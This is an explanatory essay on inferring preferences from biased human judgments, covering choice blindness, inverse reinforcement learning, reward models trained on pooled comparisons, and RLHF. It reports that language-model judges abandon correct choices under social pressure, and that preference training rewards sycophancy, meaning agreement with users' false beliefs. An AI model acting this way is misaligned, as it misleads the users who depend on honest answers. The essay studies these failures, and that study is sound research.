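A judge's account of a decision is even less reliable if the judge can't remember which option they chose. Psychologists study this by secretly swapping the options after someone has chosen and asking the person to explain the choice. When Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces in 2005, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

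In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this on the kind of work that produces training data for chatbots. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the 20, the next page showed only the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify that choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four.

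One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But justifications like this one were a minority:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
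| Reasons that fit the rejected answer on display | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Praise too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 69 justifications that fit the original choice suggest that people often remembered something of their real reasons. They may have typed what they already had in mind without reading the page closely. Wu also reports that nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or realised only when the questionnaire prompted them.

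Fifty crowdworkers is a small sample, and their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An interviewer who had fought for a candidate in committee would surely notice if a form recorded him as rejecting her. The experiment also tests whether people remember what they chose, and someone can remember a choice perfectly without knowing what caused it. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust written justifications as a record of a judge's criteria, at least when the judge had little at stake.

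### Language-model judges and corrupted labels

Developers sometimes replace human annotators with language models, so Wu also tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

The models had an advantage over the crowdworkers because they could check their earlier reply, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state a choice without reasons, the error became significantly more common in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models remained almost perfect. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the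 time. Several of the fifteen, including GPT-4o-mini, were small or are now old, so current models may behave differently. A model's ability to look up what it chose also doesn't show that it can report why it made that choice.

Wu's last experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of 160,800 recorded comparisons and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched comparisons fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong, or 33% for the larger model.

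Accuracy holds up because random reversals weaken a preference without overturning it. If people prefer one answer 70% of the time and a fifth of the labels are then reversed, that answer still wins 62% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A model can therefore rank the two answers correctly while scoring them closer together. But it matters a lot which comparisons are reversed. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

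The people training the model could also miss the damage. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. When half the labels were reversed, the corrupted model's scores for its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, but a model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

The 91% is not an error rate for real training data, because in ordinary annotation nobody secretly swaps labels and the system records the annotator's click before anyone asks for a reason. Accidents do sometimes change labels, though. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed until months after release.

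Random reversals are also a poor model of homophily, which biases every comparison in the same direction. In the running example, homophily can lead the judge to usually choose a slightly weaker candidate, and collecting more of the judge's decisions would only confirm that preference. Wu could test the models on comparisons with their original labels, but a firm, like the developers of the radiology systems, would normally have only more decisions from the same judges.

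### What a judge's denial is worth

Sincere misdescription has the best experimental support of the possible explanations for the judge's claim that only skill counts, because Uhlmann and Cohen removed the bias by setting the criteria early. The case for simple ignorance depends more on Nisbett and Wilson's disputed studies and on the gaps that policy capturing reveals, some of which close when researchers ask better questions. Wu's swaps add little support for ignorance, since they mostly concern memory. Concealment is hard to rule out in any of these experiments, including those of Norton and colleagues.

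Showing the judge two résumés that are identical except for squash may not reveal whether squash influences their choices, for a reason Cunningham (2017) explains in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*. Suppose someone unknowingly prefers men but consciously wants to treat the sexes equally. If two résumés differ only in sex, this person sees that sex is the only possible reason to prefer one and declares a tie. If one candidate also has a PhD and the other an MBA, the person feels drawn to the man's résumé and can't tell how much of the attraction is due to the degree. Cunningham compares this to a blind man with a guide dog, who feels the pull on the leash without knowing what the dog has seen.

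Cunningham offers this as a pattern to look for, and it would make a judge harder to audit. A similarity weight of 0.8 could show up as zero when two candidates differ only in their similarity to the judge, then reappear when they also differ in other ways, as real candidates always do. An auditor would do better to estimate the weight from many pairs that each differ in several respects. That still would not show whether the judge was unaware of the preference, because a judge who was hiding it would also declare a tie between identical résumés and favour the similar candidate only when another difference offered an excuse.

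Confidential interviews are better at uncovering concealment, as the frankness of Rivera's judges suggests. In firms like theirs, a scoring sheet that mentions only skill may reflect the form's design more than the honesty of the person who filled it in.

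## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from biased choices

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need the judge's own explanation of a decision, which helps when that explanation may be wrong. In the running example, the method accurately recovers the similarity weight of 0.8, then treats that weight as one of the judge's values. This second step rests on an assumption the researcher made before looking at the choices, not on the choices themselves.

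### From choices to a reward function

The method divides behaviour into states, which are the situations a person faces, and actions, which are the things they could do in each situation. In the running example, each state is a pair of candidates, and the judge can pick A or B. The researcher then writes a trial reward function with adjustable weights. A simple one for this example is v·q + w·s, where q and s are the skill and similarity of the person picked, and v and w are the weights to find.

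Next the researcher needs a behavioural model. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

P(action a in state x) = exp(βQ(x, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, b)), summing over every available action b.

Q(x, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, including later rewards. The running example has no later steps, so Q is the reward for the candidate picked. The number β measures how consistent the person is. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always take the best action. With two options and β set to 1, the formula reduces to σ(reward of A − reward of B), the rule the judge in the example follows.

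Any set of trial weights gives a probability for each recorded decision. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and the algorithm searches for the weights that maximise it. Suppose the record holds 100 comparisons between equally skilled candidates, one similar to the judge and one not, and the judge picked the similar one 69 times. Skill cancels out, leaving only w, the weight on similarity, to fit. The logarithm of the likelihood is −69.3 when w is 0, −61.9 when w is 0.8, and −68.0 when w is 1.6. The record is about 1,600 times as probable when w is 0.8 as when it is 0, and no other value makes it noticeably more probable.

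For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving, the algorithm must also work out a good plan for each set of trial weights. This takes far more computing, but the principle is the same.

With enough comparisons that vary in both skill and similarity, the fitted reward function is q + 0.8s, where q is the candidate's skill and s is 1 if the candidate resembles the judge and 0 otherwise. Suppose candidate A has a skill of 2.0 and resembles the judge, while candidate B has a skill of 2.5 and does not. The fitted rewards are 2.8 for A and 2.5 for B, so a system that maximises the fitted reward hires A. That choice is 0.3 units better than hiring B if the judge really values similarity that much, but 0.5 units worse if the judge values only skill.

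### Four explanations for the same choices

The judge may want similar colleagues for their own sake, perhaps like the law partner who imagined sharing a table with a new associate at 2 a.m. Or the judge may care about retention or teamwork and think that similar people stay longer or cooperate better. The judge may also care only about skill but overestimate it in similar people, for example by taking an easy conversation as proof of client skills. Finally, the judge may see everyone's skill correctly and intend to choose on skill alone, but favour a fellow marathon runner at the moment of decision and regret it later.

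| Explanation | What the judge values | Where the 0.8 comes from | Better choice for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity is wanted for itself | Skill and similarity | The judge's values | A |
| Similarity seems to predict retention or teamwork | Skill, and retention or teamwork | The judge's forecast | A if the true benefit is worth more than 0.5 units of skill, otherwise B |
| Similarity inflates perceived skill | Skill | The judge's perception | B |
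| Similarity sways the moment of choice | Skill | An impulse | B |

In all four cases, the choice depends only on (qA − qB) + 0.8(sA − sB). The four explanations therefore give the same probability for any given comparison, and all would fit a million decisions equally well.

The right response depends on why the judge favours similar candidates. If the judge wants similar colleagues for themselves, a system working for the judge should keep the weight on similarity, unless someone with authority over the judge decides that this preference should not count. If the judge was using similarity to forecast retention, the system should replace the forecast with the measured effect. It should use a weight of 0.3 if similar hires bring benefits worth 0.3 units, and drop similarity once it has a better way to predict retention.

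If the judge misperceives skill, the system should score candidates on skill itself. That is hard when the only skill scores in the record are the judge's own, because they already include the extra 0.8. A regression would then find a similarity weight of zero, and the system would inherit the whole bias through the skill scores. If the judge instead acts on impulse, the scores are sound and the system can recommend B. It could also help the judge stick to the intention of choosing B, for example by asking for a decision before the judge learns about the marathon.

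Real judges may favour similar candidates for several reasons at once. A weight of 0.8 on similarity could consist of 0.3 for enjoying their company, 0.2 for correctly predicting that they will stay in the job and 0.3 for overestimating their skill, and the choices would not show the split. Experiments that vary one reason at a time can separate them, but an ordinary hiring record contains no such experiments.

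### An employer with no preference for similar people

Candidates who resemble an employer can do better even if the employer has none of these four tendencies. *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) models employers who do not prefer their own group and know that the groups are equally good, but can judge applicants from their own group more accurately. When such an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that person is likely to share the employer's background.

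To see why, suppose quality is normally distributed in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The employer's impression of each applicant is the applicant's quality plus normally distributed noise with variance n. A sensible employer discounts noisy impressions by multiplying them by 1/(1 + n), which gives the best estimate of quality. If n is 0.25 for similar applicants and 1 for everyone else, the employer multiplies impressions by 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

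The estimates average zero in both groups, so the employer does not think less of dissimilar applicants as a whole. But the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 for similar applicants and only 0.71 for dissimilar ones, because the employer pulls less reliable impressions closer to the average. As a result, similar applicants are increasingly overrepresented at higher estimates. If equal numbers apply from each group, similar applicants outnumber dissimilar ones by 1.7 to 1 among those with estimates above 1, by 5.4 to 1 above 2 and by 36 to 1 above 3. When more people apply for each job, the winning estimate is higher, so hiring favours similar applicants more strongly.

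Applicants similar to the employer are also over-represented at the bottom, so an employer who only wanted to reject the worst tenth would turn down mostly people from their own group.

Inverse reinforcement learning would infer the wrong values for this employer. If two applicants both have a true quality of 2, the employer's estimate will average 1.6 for the similar one and 1.0 for the other. With these amounts of noise, the employer picks the similar one about 83% of the time. A researcher who knew the true qualities and fitted a reward function to such choices would find a large positive weight on similarity, although the employer gives it no value. Among applicants with a true quality of −2, the weight would be negative. But a firm that interviews only people who have passed a demanding screen has few such applicants in its records, so the researcher would have little evidence of the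 error.

Cornell and Welch predict that this kind of discrimination is most likely to arise and persist where quality matters but is hard to observe. Elite law firms fit that description because their interviews had no technical part, though many of their judges also wanted pleasant colleagues. Where the cause is that judges know more about applicants like themselves, penalising those applicants would be a poor remedy, because it would discard accurate knowledge such as the Yale banker's understanding of which degrees were hard. Learning more about the other applicants, for instance with a work test, would address the cause.

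### Whether similarity predicts anything

If the judge was making a forecast, the right weight to give similarity depends on how people like the judge turn out. The best evidence in favour of giving it weight comes from lending. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, used data on the religion and caste of borrowers and loan officers at an Indian bank. The bank rotated its officers, so whether a borrower faced someone from their own group was largely a matter of timing. Borrowers with an officer from their own group got more credit and put up less collateral. They also repaid better, even after that officer had left.

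Simple favouritism should have made repayment worse, since officers would have lent to people they ought to have turned down. The improvement also continued after the officer left, which makes it harder to explain as personal loyalty or pressure. Loan sizes also varied more within groups, as one would expect if officers could tell good borrowers from bad ones, much as in Cornell and Welch's model. The researchers write in VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* that they had expected to find discrimination out of personal distaste, and were surprised that the benefits of a shared background outweighed its effect on default.

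By contrast, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) found in *The Cost of Friendship* that venture capitalists were more likely to invest together if they shared an ethnic background, university or former employer, and that these joint investments were less likely to succeed. They attribute the lower success rate mainly to poor decisions after the investment rather than to picking worse companies.

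The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A shared background seems to have helped the loan officer assess someone, but it seems to have hurt the venture capitalists' joint decisions, perhaps because people who think alike challenge each other less. An interviewer may do both, assessing a stranger and then working with them for years. Neither study measured hiring, so neither gives a value to replace the judge's 0.8. But they do show that a firm cannot assume the true value is zero, or even that it is positive.

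### Why more choices cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of how a judge would choose between every possible pair of candidates is not enough on its own to work out what the judge values.

A policy, π, describes what a person does in every state. A planner, p, is a behavioural model that turns a reward function, R, into a policy. The pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

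To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R.

The judge's choices therefore cannot rule out that the judge wants to hire the least skilled applicant but is so bad at it that they usually hire the most skilled. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system with no assumptions about the planner cannot guarantee a small loss either. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

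Most scientists would reply that such explanations are absurdly contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and consider three absurd explanations:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour anyway.
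- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the action they hate most.

Each of these explanations takes a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation of a human being probably has to be longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans in a way that frustrates those wants, since reversing both the wants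 and the planning adds almost nothing to the program.

The one-line theorem is beyond dispute. The result about absurd explanations depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by arguments about how complicated human judgments of rationality are.

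People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. A system cannot learn these assumptions from observed behaviour alone, so someone has to build them in, and choosing them is partly an ethical decision.

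The fairly weak assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want rules out the possibility that the judge wants unskilled staff. It does much less to separate the four explanations of the similarity weight, because the judge is reasonably competent under all of them. A researcher who goes further and prefers explanations with fewer mistakes will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the judge values similarity for its own sake, because a judge with that preference makes no systematic mistakes.

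### What a wrong behavioural model costs

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning in practice avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate worked out what researchers gain from this and what happens when they fix the wrong planner.

Their first result is that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, several reward functions may still fit the data, but they all rank every possible policy in the same order in the environment where the person acted. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the system stays in that environment.

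Two reward functions that explain a judge's choices equally well at one firm can lead to different hires at another. Suppose a judge values a new hire staying as much as 4 units of skill, and hires similar to the judge are 20 percentage points more likely to stay at this firm. Similarity is then worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units, so the judge's choices look the same whether the reward function gives 4 for staying or 0.8 for similarity. At a firm where similar people are no more likely to stay, only the second reward function would still favour similar candidates, by 0.8 units. Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of data from the original environment can guarantee that a learned reward function will transfer safely to another, even if the two environments barely differ. In the worst case, the learned reward function is as far from the true one as their measure allows.

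They also ask how wrong the behavioural model can be before the inference fails. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β, the person's consistency, and still recover the correct ranking of policies. Any other error in the model can make the full ranking wrong. The researcher can still identify the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the researcher instead assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can make the inference fail.

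In the running example, inference fails even the easier test if the judge values only skill. The judge picks A over B 57% of the time, although B is better by the judge's own standard. Because the more frequent choice is wrong, the inference is wrong too. The same happens in every comparison where the dissimilar candidate leads by less than 0.8 units. If the lead were always larger, the bias would change how often the judge picked the better candidate, but the judge would still usually pick that candidate, and a system could learn whom to hire.

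Skalse and Abate's most pessimistic results show that the error in the inferred reward function can be very large if the researcher is even slightly wrong about what outcomes a person expects from their actions, or about how heavily that person discounts the future. The first mistake can arise when a judge overestimates how long similar people stay. These are worst-case results, and a typical error may be far smaller. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for tiny changes in observed behaviour, but they note that the proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and that ruling such people out might help.

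### Modelling the bias, or learning it

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) replaces the standard behavioural model with one that allows for false beliefs and temptation. It starts from the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Under the standard model, one would infer that this person likes smoking. The paper represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd when it is d steps away, so a larger k gives a nearby reward more weight relative to a better one further off. The algorithm then calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given what the person did.

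In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, someone walking through a small town eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their model, which does, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, but it rises if the researcher starts more confident that people do not act at random.

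A person's route, as well as their destination, is evidence of what they want. In another example, Alice takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the shop. Alice's path suggests that she set out for the café and gave in to temptation, and Beth's suggests that she expected to give in if she passed the shop. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such paths, temptation was also the explanation they rated highest. This agreement shows that the model's assumptions match those people make about each other, which is useful, but it isn't independent proof of what Alice wanted.

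An interviewer who asks a colleague to hide the hobbies section before reading a résumé is behaving like Beth. The request is good evidence about whether the interviewer approves of being swayed by a shared hobby, but firms usually record only the verdict.

Biased choices can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational ones, if the researcher models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harms the inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so their path doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A researcher who knows about the optimism learns more from the second person, but one who doesn't may draw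 the wrong conclusion.

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so one approach is to learn from data both how people plan and what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They trained a neural network to imitate how the simulated people planned, then used it to infer what those people wanted. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

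| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner, with true rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect optimality | 67.0% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. With no constraint on either the planner or the rewards, the network found combinations that reproduced the behaviour but were almost useless for explaining what the person wanted. Both successful versions needed outside help and assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues had reservations even about these. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned networks about 87%, so the network's imprecision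 cancelled much of the benefit of its flexibility.

Starting from a near-optimal planner would also be a problem in the running example. The network would begin with a model of a judge who chooses well, and under that model q + 0.8s explains every choice. Because the judge's bias is perfectly regular, it leaves no unexplained behaviour from which the network could learn to change that model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful about models that are only roughly right. They prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, a hypothetical person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred reward function could still be badly wrong. But the example is contrived, since it alters the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,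 the expected squared error in the reward function's weights is at most a constant times the error in the behavioural model, so improving the model lowers the maximum expected error. The condition means roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them more likely to choose vanilla.

Skalse and Abate object that this result compares reward functions by their raw weights, which can be close even when the functions recommend very different behaviour. They also object that nobody has established how often the condition holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Hong and colleagues' optimism seems fair for single choices like the judge's. If a judge valued only skill and had a similarity bias of 0.05, the fitted reward function would have an error of 0.05. But the judge in the running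 example has a bias of 0.8, which is not small.

The researchers also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed their behavioural model from a near-perfect player to one more like these real players, their estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This worked because they had placed the pad themselves, so they knew that a player who crashed to the left of it had not wanted to land there. A firm that studies its interviewers' decisions does not already know what the interviewers were aiming for.

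### Evidence from outside the choices

The theorem holds because a person's behaviour constrains the planner and the reward function only in combination. Independent evidence about either one can distinguish between pairs that fit the behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues got such evidence from the tasks with known rewards, which showed how the simulated people planned.

A firm could get something comparable from outcomes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose a researcher knows how likely a heart attack is for each combination of symptoms and test results. A doctor who weighs the two possible mistakes consistently will treat every patient whose probability is above some threshold, and the researcher can infer from that threshold how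 bad the doctor considers unnecessary treatment compared with a missed heart attack. Only doubtful cases provide this information, because any doctor would make the same decision in clear-cut ones.

The method can still work when some doctors decide badly, for example by ignoring part of the evidence. It can also estimate separate thresholds for different groups, for example to check whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients alike. In hiring, it might show that interviewers accept applicants like themselves who have a 50% chance of doing well but require a 65% chance from everyone else. The interviewers could then no longer defend the difference as an accurate judgement that applicants like them have better prospects.

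Unequal thresholds would not show why the interviewer was more lenient, because wanting similar colleagues, overrating similar candidates and being swayed by them would all produce the same gap. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the researcher knows the true probabilities, which they admit is rarely the case. This assumption is a particular problem in hiring, because a firm learns how well people do only if it hires them.

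Using outside evidence also requires assumptions. A judge's statement that only skill counts is itself behaviour, and a planner could produce it whatever the judge valued. It is evidence of the judge's values only if we assume that people's statements about their values are at least partly true. Performance records show what the judge should have done only if we assume that the judge wanted good performance. These assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that every choice reflects what the judge values, and people can argue about them openly.

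Suppose the firm tracks its hires and finds that those who resembled the judge performed no better, worked no better in teams and left just as soon. If the judge had favoured similar candidates because they seemed likely to work better in teams or stay longer, the system should now set the similarity weight to zero and pick B. If the judge simply likes working with similar people, the finding gives the judge no reason to change, and A is still the better choice for the judge.

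## What preference models learn from pooled comparisons

The running example has had a single judge so far. Most preference models learn from many judges, and developers usually pool the comparisons without identifying the judge who made each one. This omission matters when judges favour candidates like themselves, because whether a candidate resembles the judge depends on who is judging. It would hardly matter for a criterion like typing speed, since a fast typist is fast whoever the judge is.

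### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers usually fit preference models with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The judge in the running example already follows this rule, with r = q + 0.8s.

In practice a neural network produces the scores. As in inverse reinforcement learning, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, here by minimising the average of this loss:

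loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen option one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen option one unit below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change it.

For a chatbot, the options are answers to a prompt, and the score r(x, y) can depend on the prompt x and the answer y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then have the chatbot generate answers, score them with the preference model and adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(c·r(x, y)), where c is the strength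 of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A feature that tends to accompany high scores therefore becomes more common, whether or not the judges would endorse it.

### Similarity when the judge is missing

Suppose the firm's interviewers and candidates are either A-type or B-type, where A and B now refer to types of people rather than the two candidates in earlier sections. Of the interviewers, 80% are A-type and 20% are B-type, and each has a similarity weight of 0.8 for their own type.

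When an A-type and a B-type candidate are equally skilled, A-type judges prefer the A-type candidate 69% of the time and B-type judges do so 31% of the time. In the pooled records, the A-type candidate wins

0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 61.4% of these comparisons.

The score difference that gives 61.4% is log(0.614/0.386), or about 0.46. The model cannot learn that judges favour their own type, because its data doesn't include the judge's type. Instead, it learns that being A-type adds 0.46 units of skill.

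The B-type judges reduced the weight from 0.8 to 0.46, much as the reversed labels in Wu's experiment weakened a preference without overturning it. Although the judges favoured people like themselves, the model favours A-types whoever is using it. It will recommend A-type candidates over equally good B-types to a B-type interviewer, who would lean the other way. It will also go on favouring A-types in a new office staffed entirely by B-types.

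With a 50/50 panel, the A-type candidate wins half the time and the learned weight is zero, though every judge is as partial as before. This is better for candidates than facing any one of these judges. But we can infer very little from it about what the judges value, since a panel that cared only about skill would also produce a weight of zero. The weight also depends entirely on who is on the panel. If A-types replace the B-type interviewers, the weight becomes nonzero again, even though nobody has changed their mind.

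If the model is given each judge's type, it can learn the true rule, q + 0.8s, and predict A-type and B-type judges equally well. But if the firm uses those predictions to choose candidates for each interviewer, it will give A-type interviewers A-type candidates and B-type interviewers B-type ones, including some who are up to 0.8 units less skilled than the alternative. These choices reflect the judges' full homophily, which pooling had diluted.

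In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try a compromise for chatbots by learning separate weights for each annotator, but only on features the developer has selected. A user who prefers paragraphs to bullet points could then get them without also getting an ideological echo chamber. In hiring, the firm would have to decide which of an interviewer's tastes the system may cater to.

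### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity or the hours a radiologist has already worked.

They prove that hidden context turns preference learning into a kind of election. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, and the model can assign any score to any option. The Bradley–Terry scores then rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others:

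BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b), where P also averages over the hidden context.

The Borda count is a voting rule in which the more rivals an option beats on a voter's list, the more points it earns from that voter. Developers who pool comparisons are using this rule, probably without having chosen it.

The rule counts wins and takes little account of how much each win matters to the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by an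 average of 3.2 units, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons.

A better algorithm can't fix this from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would do more harm than good on average, but each user would still choose as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method given only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit.

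Hidden context is fairly harmless if it adds the same kind of random noise to every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Tiredness that made judges equally erratic about everyone would be an example. Homophily is different because a change in the judge's type helps one candidate and hurts another. The voting analogy raises another problem, since the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. A B-type interviewer who knew that A-types were in the majority could mark A-type candidates down more than they deserved, to offset the majority's influence on the model.

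As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each option's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, option a has a mean μa and a standard deviation σa, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A wide distribution means that verdicts on that option vary in ways the recorded features don't explain.

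The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When the model was trained on only one of these sets, the answers themselves accounted for 89% (helpful) or 77% (harmless) of the variation in scores. When the researchers mixed the sets and hid which was which, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the model lacked relevant information. They also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution, at the level it would exceed 99% of the time. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The cautious scoring cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

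The firm could tell from a wide distribution that its interviewers disagree, but not why, since both erratic and partial judges can widen the scores. Cautious scoring, which places everyone near the bottom of their range, could even do harm in hiring. Suppose the panel is half A-type and half B-type, but only one in ten applicants is B-type. B-type applicants would mostly be compared with A-types, so the judges' types would affect most of their results, while A-type applicants would mostly be compared with each other, and a judge's type would favour neither. The model would therefore give B-types the wider distribution, and cautious scoring would mark them down even though the panel as a whole has no preference against them.

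### Answers that agree with the user

A chatbot's preference model usually has information that the hiring model lacks, because prompts often reveal what the user thinks. If the user is also the judge, an answer that expresses the user's opinion resembles the judge in that respect. The model can then learn to reward agreement with the user, whatever the opinion. Balancing the panel no longer helps because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, if half the users hold one view and half hold the opposite, both halves prefer answers that agree with them.

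The result is sycophancy, which means endorsing what a user believes even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that human judges reward it. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

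That finding is hard to interpret because agreeing with the user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

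| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

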